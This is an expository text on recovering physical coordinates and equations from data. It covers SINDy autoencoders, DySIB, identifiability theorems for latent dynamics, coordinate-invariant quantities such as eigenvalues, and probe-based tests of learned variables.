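The *SINDy autoencoder* allows nonlinear dynamics but is designed to find equations with few terms. SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, builds equations from a prepared list of terms called a library. For two variables, the library might contain 1, z₁, z₂, z₁², z₁z₂ and z₂². SINDy selects terms by fitting a coefficient for each one in each equation while pushing most coefficients to zero.

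In ordinary SINDy, a person supplies the variables. Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, trained the variables and the coefficients together. Let z = E(x), let f(z) be the fitted equations, and let J_E and J_D be the matrices of partial derivatives of the encoder and decoder. The loss is

L = |x − D(z)|² + λ₁|dx/dt − J_D f(z)|² + λ₂|J_E dx/dt − f(z)|² + λ₃ · (average size of the coefficients).

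The first term is the reconstruction error. The second converts the predicted rate of change of z into a rate of change of the data and compares it with the measured one. The third makes the same comparison in the latent space. The fourth is an L1 penalty, here applied to the equation's coefficients rather than the latent variables. Every 500 passes through the data, the researchers permanently set all coefficients below 0.1 to zero. At the end, they trained for another 1,000 passes without the L1 penalty so that the remaining coefficients could grow back to their best values.

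Their main test used the Lorenz system, three equations with seven terms that produce chaotic motion. They turned its three variables into 128 measured values by combining the variables and their cubes with six fixed patterns. The network had three latent variables and a library of all products of those variables up to third order, giving 60 possible coefficients. The table compares the equations from the best seven-term model with the true ones.

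| Rate of change | Lorenz system | Learned by the network | After a change of variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| dz₁/dt | −10z₁ + 10z₂ | −10.0z₁ − 10.9z₂ | −10.0z₁ + 10.0z₂ |
| dz₂/dt | 28z₁ − z₂ − z₁z₃ | −0.9z₂ + 9.6z₁z₃ | 27.7z₁ − 0.9z₂ − 5.5z₁z₃ |
| dz₃/dt | −2.67z₃ + z₁z₂ | −7.1 − 2.7z₃ − 3.1z₁z₂ | −2.7z₃ + 5.5z₁z₂ |

The learned equations have the right number of terms, but in the wrong places. Champion and colleagues then rescaled each variable and shifted z₃ by a constant to get the last column. Making all three variables 5.5 times larger as well turns the two coefficients that are still far off into −1 and 1, and brings every coefficient within about 10% of the true one. This is a strong result for a network that had only the 128 measurements and their rates of change.

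But the researchers could choose that shift because they knew the Lorenz equations. Replacing z₃ by z₃ − 28 in the true system removes the term 28z₁ from the second equation and adds a constant to the third, so the total stays at seven terms. Counting terms therefore can't determine where the zero of z₃ should be.

Of ten networks trained from different random starting points, only two ended with seven terms. Two ended with ten, one with eleven and five with fifteen or more. The ten-term models had a slightly lower error than the seven-term ones and predicted the motion for about as long. Champion and colleagues chose the model with the fewest terms and used error to break ties. Choosing by error alone would have led to a ten-term model. The preference for short equations was right here, but the data alone did not require it.

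The test was also favourable because it was designed so that a short polynomial law in three variables existed, and the researchers supplied the number of variables. In Trenta and colleagues' comparison, the same kind of network found only one of two pendulums.

Noise is another obstacle, because the loss depends on rates of change. At the Lorenz data's time step of 0.02, independent errors of 0.01 in two neighbouring measurements become an error of about 0.7 in the rate computed from their difference. Champion and colleagues state that their method needs nearly noise-free data. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) proposes adding a network, trained jointly with the rest, that separates the noise from the signal.

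### Large variables make small coefficients

A penalty on coefficients depends on the units of the latent variables, and the encoder is free to choose those units. Suppose a latent variable obeys

dz/dt = az².

Let the encoder multiply it by c, so that w = cz, and let the decoder divide by c. Then

dw/dt = c · az² = (a/c)w².

The motion and the reconstruction are unchanged, but the coefficient has fallen from a to a/c. With c = 100, the penalty is a hundredth of what it was. This penalty therefore rewards large latent variables, whereas the L1 penalty on latent variables rewarded small ones.

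Multiplying all the latent variables by c multiplies constant terms by c, leaves the coefficients of linear terms unchanged, divides those of quadratic terms by c and divides those of cubic terms by c². A penalty that appears to favour short equations can therefore also favour particular kinds of terms.

Cutting off small coefficients makes the problem worse. In the Lorenz system, the term z₁z₂ has a coefficient of 1. If the latent variables were twenty times larger than the Lorenz variables, its coefficient would be 0.05. The rule that removes everything below 0.1 would then delete the term, even though the system's behavior depends on it. If the latent variables were very small, a spurious cubic term could have a large coefficient and survive.

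In Champion and colleagues' experiment, the latent variables came out smaller than the true ones, by a factor of about 5.5 for z₁, 6 for z₂ and 10 for z₃. The penalty had a small weight, λ₃ = 0.00001, so other influences on the scale, such as the random starting weights, were probably stronger. The third term of the loss counteracts the penalty by favoring smaller latent variables, since shrinking them also shrinks any error measured in latent units, but the researchers had switched that term off for the Lorenz system by setting λ₂ to zero.

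Fixing the variance of each latent variable at 1 stops both effects. The coefficients are then comparable between training runs on the same data, but they depend on how widely the system moved during the recordings. Recording larger swings would change the coefficients even if the law stayed the same.

The pendulum equation avoids the problem as long as the library contains sin w but no rescaled versions such as sin(w/2), because the sine then fixes the unit as the radian.

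### Predicting the future without drawing it

The methods so far all require a decoder that reproduces the measurements, so their latent variables have to account for everything visible, including details unrelated to the motion. Martini and colleagues removed the decoder. Their method, the Dynamical Symmetric Information Bottleneck (DySIB), produced the ring-shaped latent space in the first section.

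DySIB takes two short windows from a video, a past window X and a future window Y that starts one frame later. The same encoder turns them into noisy latent vectors Z_X and Z_Y. The loss is

L = I(X; Z_X) + I(Y; Z_Y) − β I(Z_X; Z_Y),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first two terms keep the latent vectors simple. In practice they are the KL penalty of a variational autoencoder. The third rewards latent vectors whose past reveals their future. Unlike in a β-VAE, a larger β here makes the penalty relatively weaker, and the researchers set β to 100.

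Since the information can't be computed directly, the network estimates it by matching pasts to their futures, which doesn't require generating images of the pendulum. A batch contains 1,024 pairs of past and future. From each past vector z, a small network predicts the future vector as z + δ(z), a small step from the present, with some uncertainty. It then scores all 1,024 future vectors by how probable each would be under that prediction. The estimate is high when the true future scores far above the rest, up to a limit of log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

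Without this matching task, the network could make prediction trivial by giving every frame the same latent vector. The task requires telling the true future apart from the others, so identical vectors would reduce the estimated information to zero. Some large joint-embedding world models also predict in latent space instead of generating the next image.

Martini and colleagues trained DySIB on 1,000 one-second videos of a real pendulum, reduced to 28 by 28 grey pixels, and tested it on 200 others. The estimated information rose as the number of latent variables increased to two and then levelled off, matching the pendulum's two state variables. With eight latent variables, two estimators of intrinsic dimension, including Levina and Bickel's, still gave about two, so the extra variables did not encode additional quantities.

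The wider layer also made training much more reliable. With two latent variables, a simple probe recovered the angle with an error of 1.6 degrees in the best of ten runs, but the average error was about 16 degrees. With eight variables, the average error was 0.2 degrees. The published picture of the two-dimensional latent space shows a successful run, which the researchers chose for its predictive information and not for its resemblance to the textbook. That criterion is fair, but a single training run with two variables could easily have given a worse result.

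The published picture shows the ring from the first section, which matches a polar view of the pendulum's states up to rotation and reflection. The researchers call this match unexpected, since any invertible change of the latent variables in principle leaves the information term unchanged. They attribute the match to the KL penalty, which pulls the latent vectors towards a round cloud. The ring's roundness therefore comes at least partly from the penalty, though its topology comes from the pendulum.

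The eight-variable network supports this reading. Its first two principal components explained about 90% of the variance but did not show the polar picture, although the probe could still recover the angle. The layer's width affected the coordinates but not the number of independent variables, which stayed at two.

Removing the decoder gets rid of details that don't last, but not lasting details that have nothing to do with the pendulum. Random flicker in the pixels doesn't help match past and future, so training doesn't favor storing it. But if some videos were brighter than others, brightness would be an excellent way to find the right future among 1,024 candidates, and training would strongly favor storing it along with the angle.

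### Building in mechanics

The rules so far apply to almost any system. Rules from mechanics are more specific and can remove ambiguities that simplicity leaves open, but using them means assuming more of the answer in advance.

One such rule pairs each position with a velocity. The network learns a position z, computes its rate of change instead of learning velocity as a separate latent variable, and fits an equation for the acceleration d²z/dt². Champion and colleagues applied this to simulated video of a pendulum, using a single latent variable. Five of ten networks found the correct equation, d²z/dt² = −sin z.

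Much of this success depends on what the encoder receives. If it computes z from a single image, z can depend only on the angle, because a still image contains no velocity. Mixtures such as u = (θ + ω)/√2 are then impossible. If the encoder receives two frames, they become possible again. The rate of change of u is (ω − sin θ)/√2, so

u − du/dt = (θ + sin θ)/√2.

The right-hand side always grows with θ, so u and its rate of change together determine the angle, and from that the velocity. The pair (u, du/dt) can therefore serve as a "position" and "velocity" for the pendulum, with its own acceleration equation. Pairing the variables doesn't rule out this choice, but restricting the encoder to one frame does.

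With a single frame, the latent variable can still be any stretched version of the angle, z = h(θ). Its acceleration is then

d²z/dt² = h′(θ) d²θ/dt² + h″(θ) (dθ/dt)².

Unless h is a straight line, the equation gains an extra term with the square of the velocity, so the preference for short equations favours the angle itself. The sine term then fixes the angle's scale. The researchers had supplied the number of positions, the pairing with velocity and a library that contained the sine. Training had to find the angle in the images and choose the right term.

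A second rule requires the latent variables to obey Hamilton's equations, the form that mechanics without friction takes:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

Here q is a position, p is a momentum and H is the energy, which stays constant. A network can learn the function H and compute both rates from it, so only numerical error can make the energy drift in its forecasts. For the pendulum, in the units of the first section, q = θ, p = ω and H = ω²/2 − cos θ.

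This rule does not choose between the angle and the mixtures. Written in terms of u and v, the energy is

H = (u + v)²/4 − cos((u − v)/√2),

and differentiating it gives exactly the two long equations for du/dt and dv/dt from the first section. In fact, any change of variables that preserves areas in the plane of q and p leaves Hamilton's equations intact, and a rotation does so. Another example keeps θ and replaces ω by ω + g(θ), with any smooth function g. A latent variable in the place of p is thus not necessarily the momentum. The energy fares better, since H has the same value at every state in all these coordinates.

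The rule can also be false. A real pendulum loses energy, and the area covered by a group of its states shrinks with time. A network that must conserve some learned H can fit a one-second video of a pendulum with little friction well, but over many swings it has to misrepresent either the motion or the state. Adding a friction term solves this if the modeler knows that friction is the missing effect.

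A weaker constraint penalises the rate of change itself, for example through the average of (dz/dt)². This favours slow quantities if the variance of z is fixed at 1; otherwise the encoder could satisfy the constraint by shrinking z. For example, if two independent pendulums make small swings with angular frequencies 1 and 2, their angles, scaled to variance 1, have average squared rates of 1 and 4. A single latent variable would therefore follow the slower pendulum. With two latent variables, the penalties add up to 5 whether the variables are the two separate angles or any rotated mixture of them. An equal penalty on both therefore can't separate the pendulums, just as equal penalties on weights couldn't separate principal components.

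### A formula with a learned correction

The most direct way to obtain a physical variable is to put a physical formula inside the network. The encoder then has to produce the quantities that the formula needs, such as an angle in radians, because the formula would give wrong predictions with anything else. Since few formulas describe a real system completely, the network can add a learned correction:

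dω/dt = −κ sin θ + c(θ, ω).

The parameter κ should converge to the pendulum's true constant k, and the correction c should account for everything else, such as friction. But if c is flexible enough, it can also compensate for a wrong κ by learning (κ − k) sin θ, which makes the sum of the formula and the correction exactly right. Every value of κ then predicts equally well, so the fitted κ carries no information about k.

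Penalising the size of c removes this freedom, because the loss is now lowest when the formula accounts for as much of the motion as possible. This works well if the missing effect is weak friction, −bω. Over whole swings, ω and sin θ are almost uncorrelated, so changing κ can't account for the friction, and κ settles close to k.

Choosing the coefficient that needs the smallest correction works less well when the missing effect resembles the formula. Suppose the formula for a pendulum is −κθ, the true law is −sin θ, and the angles are spread evenly between −1 and 1 radian. The correction is smallest at κ = 0.90, not at the small-swing value of 1. With angles between −0.5 and 0.5 radians, it is smallest at κ = 0.98. Gravity and rod length are the same in both cases, so a κ that changes with the size of the swings can't be their ratio.

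## Can data and a constraint together fix the true coordinates?

A flexible correction can absorb part of a physical formula, and then no amount of video determines the formula's constant. For every constraint, we should therefore ask how much freedom would remain with unlimited data and perfect training. A model is *identifiable* if any two versions that satisfy the stated assumptions and fit the data equally well differ only by a specified, limited change of the latent variables, such as a rotation or reordering. A claim of identifiability means little without a statement of the assumptions and the remaining ambiguity.

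The idea also applies to parameters. Yao, Muller and Locatello (2024), in *Marrying Causal Representation Learning with Dynamical Systems for Science*, give the example of the growth law dx/dt = abx. The values a = 2 and b = 3 produce the same curve as a = 1 and b = 6, so recordings of x can determine the product ab but not a or b separately.

### A rotation that leaves no trace

Let a and b be independent standard Gaussian variables, meaning that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotate the pair by 30 degrees:

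a′ = 0.866a − 0.5b, b′ = 0.5a + 0.866b.

The variables a′ and b′ each have variance 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, and their covariance is 0.866 · 0.5 − 0.5 · 0.866 = 0. Linear combinations of independent Gaussians are jointly Gaussian, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so a′ and b′ are again independent standard Gaussians. A decoder can undo the rotation, so both pairs fit the data equally well.

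The angle of rotation can even vary from point to point. The probability density of (a, b) is proportional to exp(−(a² + b²)/2), so it depends only on the distance r from the origin. If each point is rotated around the origin by r half-turns, (0.5, 0) moves to (0, 0.5), (1, 0) moves to (−1, 0), and (2, 0) returns to where it started, so a straight line through the origin becomes a spiral. Each point stays at the same distance from the origin, and the points on each circle remain evenly spread, so the new variables are also independent standard Gaussians. The map is invertible because r stays the same and gives the angle needed to turn each point back, but no linear correction would recover a and b.

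Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that data with a continuous distribution can always be transformed into independent variables. With two measurements, x₁ and x₂, one way is to replace x₁ by its percentile and x₂ by its percentile among all cases with the same x₁. The second percentile is uniformly distributed whatever the value of x₁, so the two new variables are independent. Starting with x₂ generally gives a different independent pair. Finding independent latent variables is therefore no evidence that they are the original ones.

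In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved a related result for models with a fixed prior. For any two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many invertible maps mix every factor with every other and leave their joint distribution unchanged. One way to build such a map is to transform each factor into a Gaussian, rotate, and reverse the transformations.

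They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets with known factors. The random starting point and the strength of the penalty affected how well the factors were separated more than the choice of method did, and they found no reliable way to pick out the well-separated models without labels. The theorem allows a network to separate the factors, but something other than fit and independence must then be responsible, such as the uncorrelated noise in a variational autoencoder. Yao and colleagues apply the theorem to physics and conclude that if the form of a law is unknown, its parameters generally can't be identified from trajectories alone.

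### Changes that reveal the axes

The 30-degree rotation cannot be detected because the cloud of points is round. Suppose a second set of recordings comes from different conditions, in which a has variance 4 and b still has variance 1. The covariance of a′ and b′ is now 0.866 · 0.5 · (4 − 1) = 1.3, so they are no longer independent. Only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees keep the variables independent under both conditions, and these just swap the variables or flip their signs.

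Correlation over time can also reveal the rotation. Suppose that a has a correlation of 0.9 with its own value one second earlier, while b has a correlation of 0.5. The covariance between a′ now and b′ one second later is then 0.866 · 0.5 · (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.17, while the same covariance between a and b is zero. If both correlations were 0.9, the covariance between a′ and b′ would also be zero, and it would not reveal the rotation.

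*Identifying Latent State Transitions in Non-Linear Dynamical Systems* (Hızlı, Yıldız and colleagues, 2025) extends these ideas to nonlinear systems whose variables influence each other. Its example is a video of a cart with a hinged pole in the wind. Each state variable depends on the whole previous state and on its own random disturbance. The disturbances must vary enough, either between labelled weather conditions or because each gust depends on the one before. For K state variables, the theorem requires 2K suitably different values of whatever drives this variation, or eight for the cart and pole.

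Under these assumptions, the data determine the states up to their order and an invertible, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each. They also determine the law of motion in the rescaled variables. This guarantee does not hold if the wind is constant. The assumption that each variable has its own disturbance also fits mechanics poorly, because a gust changes the pole's angular velocity directly but its angle only through that velocity.

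Actions can also reveal the axes. Suppose one motor moves only a and another moves only b. Each motor then moves both of the mixtures a′ and b′, so a penalty on the number of links between motors and latent variables favours a and b, which need two links instead of four. If the first motor must leave z₂ unchanged, z₂ cannot depend on a, so it must be a function of b alone. Likewise, if the second motor must leave z₁ unchanged, z₁ must be a function of a alone. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) lists such sparse mechanisms among the assumptions known to make identification possible. The assumption doesn't help if every motor moves both a and b.

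### Random motion as a ruler

Changing conditions can separate variables but still leave each on an arbitrary nonlinear scale. Random motion of a known kind can fix the scale. For example, friction quickly damps the velocity of a DNA molecule drifting in water, so steady forces and random kicks determine how it moves. Physicists call this *overdamped Langevin dynamics*.

In *From latent dynamics to meaningful representations*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained an autoencoder called DynAE, requiring the random kicks to its latent variables to have the same average size in every direction and at every point.

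This requirement fixes the coordinates up to a change of units and an *isometry*, a map that preserves all distances, such as a rotation, a reflection or a shift. If the true variables s have such kicks and z = h(s), the covariance of the kicks in z is proportional to JJᵀ, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of h and Jᵀ is its transpose. For the kicks in z to have the same size everywhere too, J must be a rotation or reflection at every point, apart from a fixed change of units. A smooth map with this property moves the whole space rigidly. This rules out the spiral, which stretches distances.

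On a real video of fluorescent DNA, DynAE's position error after the best isometric correction was 0.39, compared with 0.50 for an earlier method that also used dynamics and 1.10 for a β-VAE. In a simulation of alanine dipeptide, a small molecule, DynAE took 30 atomic coordinates as input, and its two latent variables corresponded clearly to the two angles chemists use to describe the molecule's shape.

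DynAE sets its length scale by assuming that the random kicks are equally strong everywhere, but real diffusion can be slower in some places, such as near a wall. In one dimension, stretching the axis by the right amount at each point always makes the kicks uniform. DynAE should then recover the stretched coordinate instead of the distance in micrometres.

González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning Performs Non-Linear System Identification*, use noise in a similar way but without a decoder. Their systems follow

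x(t + 1) = f(x(t)) + noise,

and the network receives only a nonlinear transformation of x. An encoder computes latent variables, and a second network f̂ moves them one step forward. As in DySIB, training rewards the networks for picking out the true next observation among many others, here by its squared distance from the prediction. This is *contrastive* learning.

They prove that the latent variables equal Lx + b, where L is an invertible matrix, and that f̂ is the true law in those coordinates. The proof assumes that f and the transformation lose no information, that the noise is Gaussian, and that training reaches the best possible solution with unlimited data. L rescales the variables so that the noise has the same size in every direction, then applies an unknown rotation.

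The step network is essential because without it, the present state serves as the best forecast of the next one during training, which is wrong for a system that keeps rotating. In simulations with linear dynamics, a linear fit explained 74% of the variance in the true variables without a step model and 99% with a linear one. For the chaotic Lorenz system, a step model that switched between many linear rules raised the share from 41% to 94%.

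### When a joint-embedding model recovers the world

A *joint-embedding* model encodes two views of the same scene, such as neighbouring video frames, and brings their latent vectors close together. One such method, LeJEPA, also makes the distribution of the vectors match a standard Gaussian, to prevent them from all becoming identical. Klindt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this recovers the variables underlying the images.

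They assume that these variables are independent standard Gaussians, and that each changes from one view to the next according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is a number between 0 and 1, the same for every variable. The encoder has as many outputs as there are variables. If the outputs are exactly Gaussian, the average squared distance between the two latent vectors is at least 2(1 − ρ) per variable, and only a rotation or reflection of the true variables reaches this minimum.

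The proof uses Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another for a Gaussian variable, to split each output into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-degree parts. The part of degree d has correlation ρᵈ between the two views. For ρ = 0.9, that is 0.9 for the linear part, 0.81 for the quadratic and 0.73 for the cubic. Any nonlinear part therefore lowers the correlation and increases the distance. For an output of variance 1, the average squared distance is 0.20 if the output is purely linear and 0.38 if it is purely quadratic.

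This rules out the spiral, which preserves the Gaussian distribution but is nonlinear. It does not rule out the fixed 30-degree rotation, because all the variables have the same ρ. Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent variables, an unchanging distribution and additive noise, only Gaussian ones guarantee linear recovery.

Assuming that all the variables have the same ρ is a strong assumption. If a slow variable had ρ = 0.99 and a fast one had ρ = 0.9, the quadratic part of the slow variable would have correlation 0.98, higher than the fast variable's 0.9. A training rule that required only uncorrelated outputs of equal variance would keep the slow variable and its square, and drop the fast one. Requiring the outputs to be jointly Gaussian prevents this particular failure, since a variable and its square are not independent.

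In simulations that met the assumptions, linear recovery explained more than 99.9% of the variance with up to 1,024 variables. For a simulated robot arm with two joints, recovery reached 95% when the joint angles came from a Gaussian distribution, but never exceeded 50% on frames of the arm carrying out a task. During the task, the angles were not Gaussian, changed at different rates and ran into the limits of the joints. The arm and the rendering were the same in both cases, so recovery depended on how the arm had moved.

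### Three speeds at one position

If the form of the law is known, identification is possible without noise. *Physics from Video* studies a position z that obeys

z″ + γ₁z′ + γ₀z = 0,

where primes denote rates of change in time. An encoder turns each frame into one latent variable f(z), and training requires this variable to obey an equation of the same form, with its own coefficients η₁ and η₀. Combining the two equations with the chain rule gives a condition at every position u that the system passes with velocity v:

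f″(u)v² + (η₁ − γ₁)f′(u)v + η₀f(u) − γ₀u f′(u) = 0.

At a fixed position, this is a quadratic equation in v, which has at most two solutions unless all its coefficients are zero. If the recordings include three different velocities at that position, the coefficients must all be zero. If this holds throughout some range of positions, f″ = 0 there, so f is a straight line over that range. The other two coefficients then give η₁ = γ₁ and η₀ = γ₀, provided f is not constant.

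A single recording of a lightly damped pendulum can provide all three velocities, because the pendulum keeps returning to the same position at lower speeds. Two full periods of video are always enough. A pendulum damped too heavily to oscillate passes any position at most twice, so it takes more than one recording, but three with suitable starting conditions are enough. In a simulation on the border between the two cases, with γ₀ = γ₁ = 4, three suitable recordings gave estimates of 4.02 and 4.04, while three unsuitable ones gave 2.35 and 2.76.

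A badly chosen penalty can prevent a network from recovering the true coordinates even when they are identifiable. The paper's penalty only keeps the latent variable from shrinking. Replacing it with a KL penalty gave 9.27 and 6.29 for the same borderline system. The KL penalty probably distorted the coordinate by forcing it toward a Gaussian distribution, which a position that decays to rest does not have.

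The frictionless case shows why two velocities are too few. Suppose z = cos 2t, which obeys z″ + 4z = 0. The latent variable 2z² − 1 equals cos 4t and obeys an equation of the same form, with 16 in place of 4. An encoder that learned this variable would satisfy the constraint exactly but give twice the true frequency. Requiring the encoder to be invertible would rule this out, because 2z² − 1 has the same value at z and −z.

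In practice, the networks recovered γ₀ accurately from long frictionless videos. *Physics from Video* argues that this is because the calculation on sampled frames has a single best answer for a sine wave. That argument assumes the latent variable already has the right frequency, so a bias towards simple encoders probably helped.

For real pendulums 0.45, 0.90 and 1.50 metres long, the method estimated lengths of 0.50, 0.97 and 1.60 metres. Estimates for the same pendulum varied by about 1% or less, but all three averages were 7% to 11% too high. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Part of the error may come from the linear equation, which ignores that larger swings take longer and so makes a pendulum seem longer than it is. For another real pendulum, 0.50 metres long, Wang and colleagues obtained 0.565 metres with the linear equation and 0.515 metres with the sine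 equation.

### Constants that need a ruler

Wang and colleagues' 2026 theory covers equations of the form z″ + a(z)z′ + b(z) = 0, in which friction and the restoring force can be nonlinear. If the data include three velocities at each position, the latent variable must again be a straight-line function of z. But for a nonlinear law, some coefficients still depend on the variable's scale, as they did for the SINDy autoencoder.

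Take a spring that obeys

z″ + δz′ + αz + βz³ + γz⁵ = 0.

If the latent variable is λz, the fitted δ and α are correct, but β comes out divided by λ² and γ by λ⁴. The video alone cannot determine β or γ, but it can determine the ratio γ/β², because the factors of λ cancel. Measuring one real displacement gives the magnitude of λ, and therefore both coefficients.

If the law itself may contain a squared velocity, the quadratic condition can't distinguish a real effect from the f″v² term produced by a bend in the coordinate. Suppose the encoder learns a pendulum's sideways displacement, y = sin θ, instead of its angle, θ. The equation for y contains the term −y(y′)²/(1 − y²), which doesn't appear in the equation for θ. Wang and colleagues use the fitted equation to calculate which change of variable removes the squared velocity. Here it is the arcsine, which turns y back into θ. In their simulation,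 this reduced the error in the coordinate from 5.6% to 0.3%.

They also show that a network can learn an accurate coordinate but an inaccurate physical constant. They simulated a cart on a spring with air resistance proportional to v|v|, which always opposes the motion. When the cart moved in only one direction, v|v| was the same as v², and the network couldn't separate air resistance from a bend in the coordinate. With six speeds in one direction, the coordinate had an error of 1.2%, but the air-resistance coefficient had an error of 45%. With two speeds in both directions, the errors were 1.1% and 1.3%.

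All these results concern a single position and its velocity. Wang and colleagues say that their theory doesn't yet extend to coupled systems with several positions. The table compares what each assumption leaves undetermined.

| Assumption | Remaining ambiguity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Independent latent variables only | Infinitely many mixtures | Hyvärinen and Pajunen; Locatello and colleagues |
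| Disturbances that differ between labelled conditions | Order, and a possibly nonlinear scale for each variable | Hızlı and colleagues |
| Temporal structure: disturbances that depend on earlier ones | Order, and a possibly nonlinear scale for each variable | Hızlı and colleagues |
| Sparse mechanisms: each action moves one variable | Order, and a possibly nonlinear scale for each variable | Two-motor example; Klindt and colleagues cite the general approach |
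| Overdamped Langevin dynamics with uniform kicks | Isometry | Wang and colleagues, 2022 |
| Contrastive learning with a step network and Gaussian noise | Affine map | González Laiz and colleagues |
| Joint embedding of Gaussian variables with equal ρ | Rotation or reflection | Klindt and colleagues |
| Linear second-order law, three velocities per position | Scale of the position; coefficients are fixed | *Physics from Video* |
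| Known nonlinear law for one position, three velocities per position | Depends on the law; scale for a cubic spring, sign and whole turns for a pendulum | Wang and colleagues, 2026 |

### Numbers that survive a change of coordinates

In the last two rows, some constants are certain although the coordinate isn't. This doesn't depend on a particular training method. Consider a damped oscillator that obeys

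z″ + 0.4z′ + 4z = 0.

Its state is s = (z, v), where v = z′, and the state changes according to ds/dt = As, with

A = [[0, 1], [−4, −0.4]],

written row by row. The *eigenvalues* of A, the rates at which its basic motions grow or rotate, solve λ² + 0.4λ + 4 = 0. They are −0.2 ± 1.99i. The real part means that swings shrink like e^(−0.2t), and the imaginary part means that they repeat with an angular frequency of 1.99, or once every 3.16 seconds if time is in seconds.

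Now let a network replace both state variables by w = h(s), where h is smooth and has a smooth inverse. Let w₀ be the value of w when the oscillator is at rest, and let J be the matrix of partial derivatives of h at that point. Close to rest, the chain rule gives

d(w − w₀)/dt ≈ JAJ⁻¹(w − w₀).

The matrices A and JAJ⁻¹ have the same eigenvalues. Every such network therefore gives the same decay rate, 0.2, and the same frequency, 1.99, even if its latent variables are nonlinear mixtures of position and velocity.

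For example, suppose a latent variable equals eᶻ, which is 1 at rest. If z has successive peaks of 0.1000, 0.0532 and 0.0283, the latent variable rises above 1 by 0.1052, 0.0546 and 0.0287 at the same moments, so the period is the same. Each peak of z is 53.2% of the one before. The ratios for the latent variable are 51.9% and 52.5%, and they approach 53.2% as the oscillation dies away. The peak heights differ, though, and measuring z in centimetres instead of metres would multiply its peak heights by 100. The choice of coordinate therefore affects the amplitude and units, but not the decay rate or frequency.

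Without a smooth inverse, a change of variable can change the decay rate and frequency. The variable z³, whose inverse isn't smooth at zero, decays at a rate of 0.6. The variable z², which can't be inverted at all, decays at 0.4 and oscillates at a frequency of 3.98. The time scale must also be correct, because playing a video at double speed doubles both the rate and the frequency, though their ratio stays at about 0.10.

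These numbers also don't determine every physical parameter. For a mass on a spring, the 4 is the stiffness divided by the mass, and the 0.4 is the friction coefficient divided by the mass. Doubling the stiffness, friction coefficient and mass leaves the motion unchanged, so the motion determines only the two ratios, just as the growth law determined only the product ab. The ratios are still physical properties of the oscillator, and a network can recover them even if none of its latent variables is a position.

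### Are some coordinates truer than others?

One view is that "true coordinates" are a convention. Physicists can describe a planet by its position and velocity, or by the size, shape and tilt of its orbit and where the planet is along it. Both descriptions give the same predictions, and Hamilton's equations keep their form in many other coordinate systems. On this view, an identifiability theorem shows which coordinates an assumption selects, but not whether those coordinates are physically special. For example, stretching the distance coordinate near a wall can make diffusion uniform in the new coordinate, but the new coordinate no longer matches the distance measured with a ruler.

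The opposing view is that some coordinates are privileged because they correspond to parts of the world that can change independently. Yao and colleagues take this causal approach, using the example of a robot arm that handles objects of different mass. Swapping the object changes the mass but not Newton's law, so a variable for mass can be used to predict the swap's effect. An arbitrary mixture of mass and friction would not correspond to any single change.

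If the form of the law is known and different parameters always produce different trajectories, fitting the law provably determines the parameters completely. If the form is unknown, pairs of recordings can help. For instance, two wind simulations might share the thickness of an atmospheric layer and differ in everything else. Training an encoder to give both recordings the same values for some latent variables, while keeping all the information needed to reproduce each recording, isolates what they share. If they share several parameters, the latent variables may still mix those parameters.

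Simple laws are another possible reason to privilege coordinates, but they don't always agree with interventions. Take two identical pendulums joined by a weak spring of strength c. For small swings, their angles obey

θ₁″ = −θ₁ − c(θ₁ − θ₂), θ₂″ = −θ₂ − c(θ₂ − θ₁).

The sum S = θ₁ + θ₂ and the difference D = θ₁ − θ₂ have simpler laws, each without the other variable:

S″ = −S, D″ = −(1 + 2c)D.

A search for short equations would choose S and D. But if someone holds the first pendulum still so that θ₁ is zero, the equation for θ₂ still applies as written, while the separate laws for S and D both fail. An experimenter who can hold one pendulum at a time therefore has a reason to choose the angles. Physicists use both pairs, and which one counts as "true" depends on whether the aim is to describe the free motion or to predict the effect of an intervention.

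Any smooth, invertible description of the pendulums gives the same two frequencies for the free motion, which are 1 and about 1.10 when c = 0.1.

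## Which tests tell a physical variable from an artefact of the constraint?

Identifiability results describe networks that satisfy every assumption and have trained perfectly on unlimited data. Real networks fall short of that, so researchers have to test the latent variables a network has learned. They can compare the variables with known quantities, retrain the network under other conditions, or change a variable and see how the output changes. An artefact of the constraint can pass any one of these tests.

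### Reading out a known quantity

The most common test is to train a probe to predict a known quantity from the latent variables, usually scored by R² on data the probe has not seen. Those data should come from separate runs of the system, because neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical. Splitting the frames at random would put near-copies of the test frames into the training set, and a flexible probe could score well by memorising them.

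The meaning of a good probe score depends on which latent variables the probe receives and how flexible it is. For small swings of the pendulum, θ and ω are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A linear probe that receives both rotated variables, u and v, recovers θ perfectly, because θ = (u − v)/√2, but one that receives only u explains half the variance of θ. If there are as many latent variables as physical ones, and a linear probe that receives all the latent variables recovers every physical one, the two sets match up to an affine transformation. They match up to order and scale only if each physical variable also scores near 1 from a single latent variable of its own.

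A nonlinear probe that predicts the physical variables from the latent ones can support only the weaker *same information* grade, and only half of it. The other half requires predicting the latent variables from the physical ones. If a third latent variable stores the brightness of the room, the probes for θ and ω still score 1, but the reverse prediction fails. A sufficiently flexible probe could even compute the angle from the raw pixels, so its score on the latent variables means little unless it is compared with its score on the pixels.

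### A proxy that scores 0.81

Suppose two physical quantities a and b each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation in the recordings is 0.9. A latent variable z stores only a. The best linear prediction of b is then 0.9z, with error variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and an R² of 0.81. An analyst who tests only for b would conclude that the network had learned b. Held-out runs don't expose the mistake if a and b are correlated in them too.

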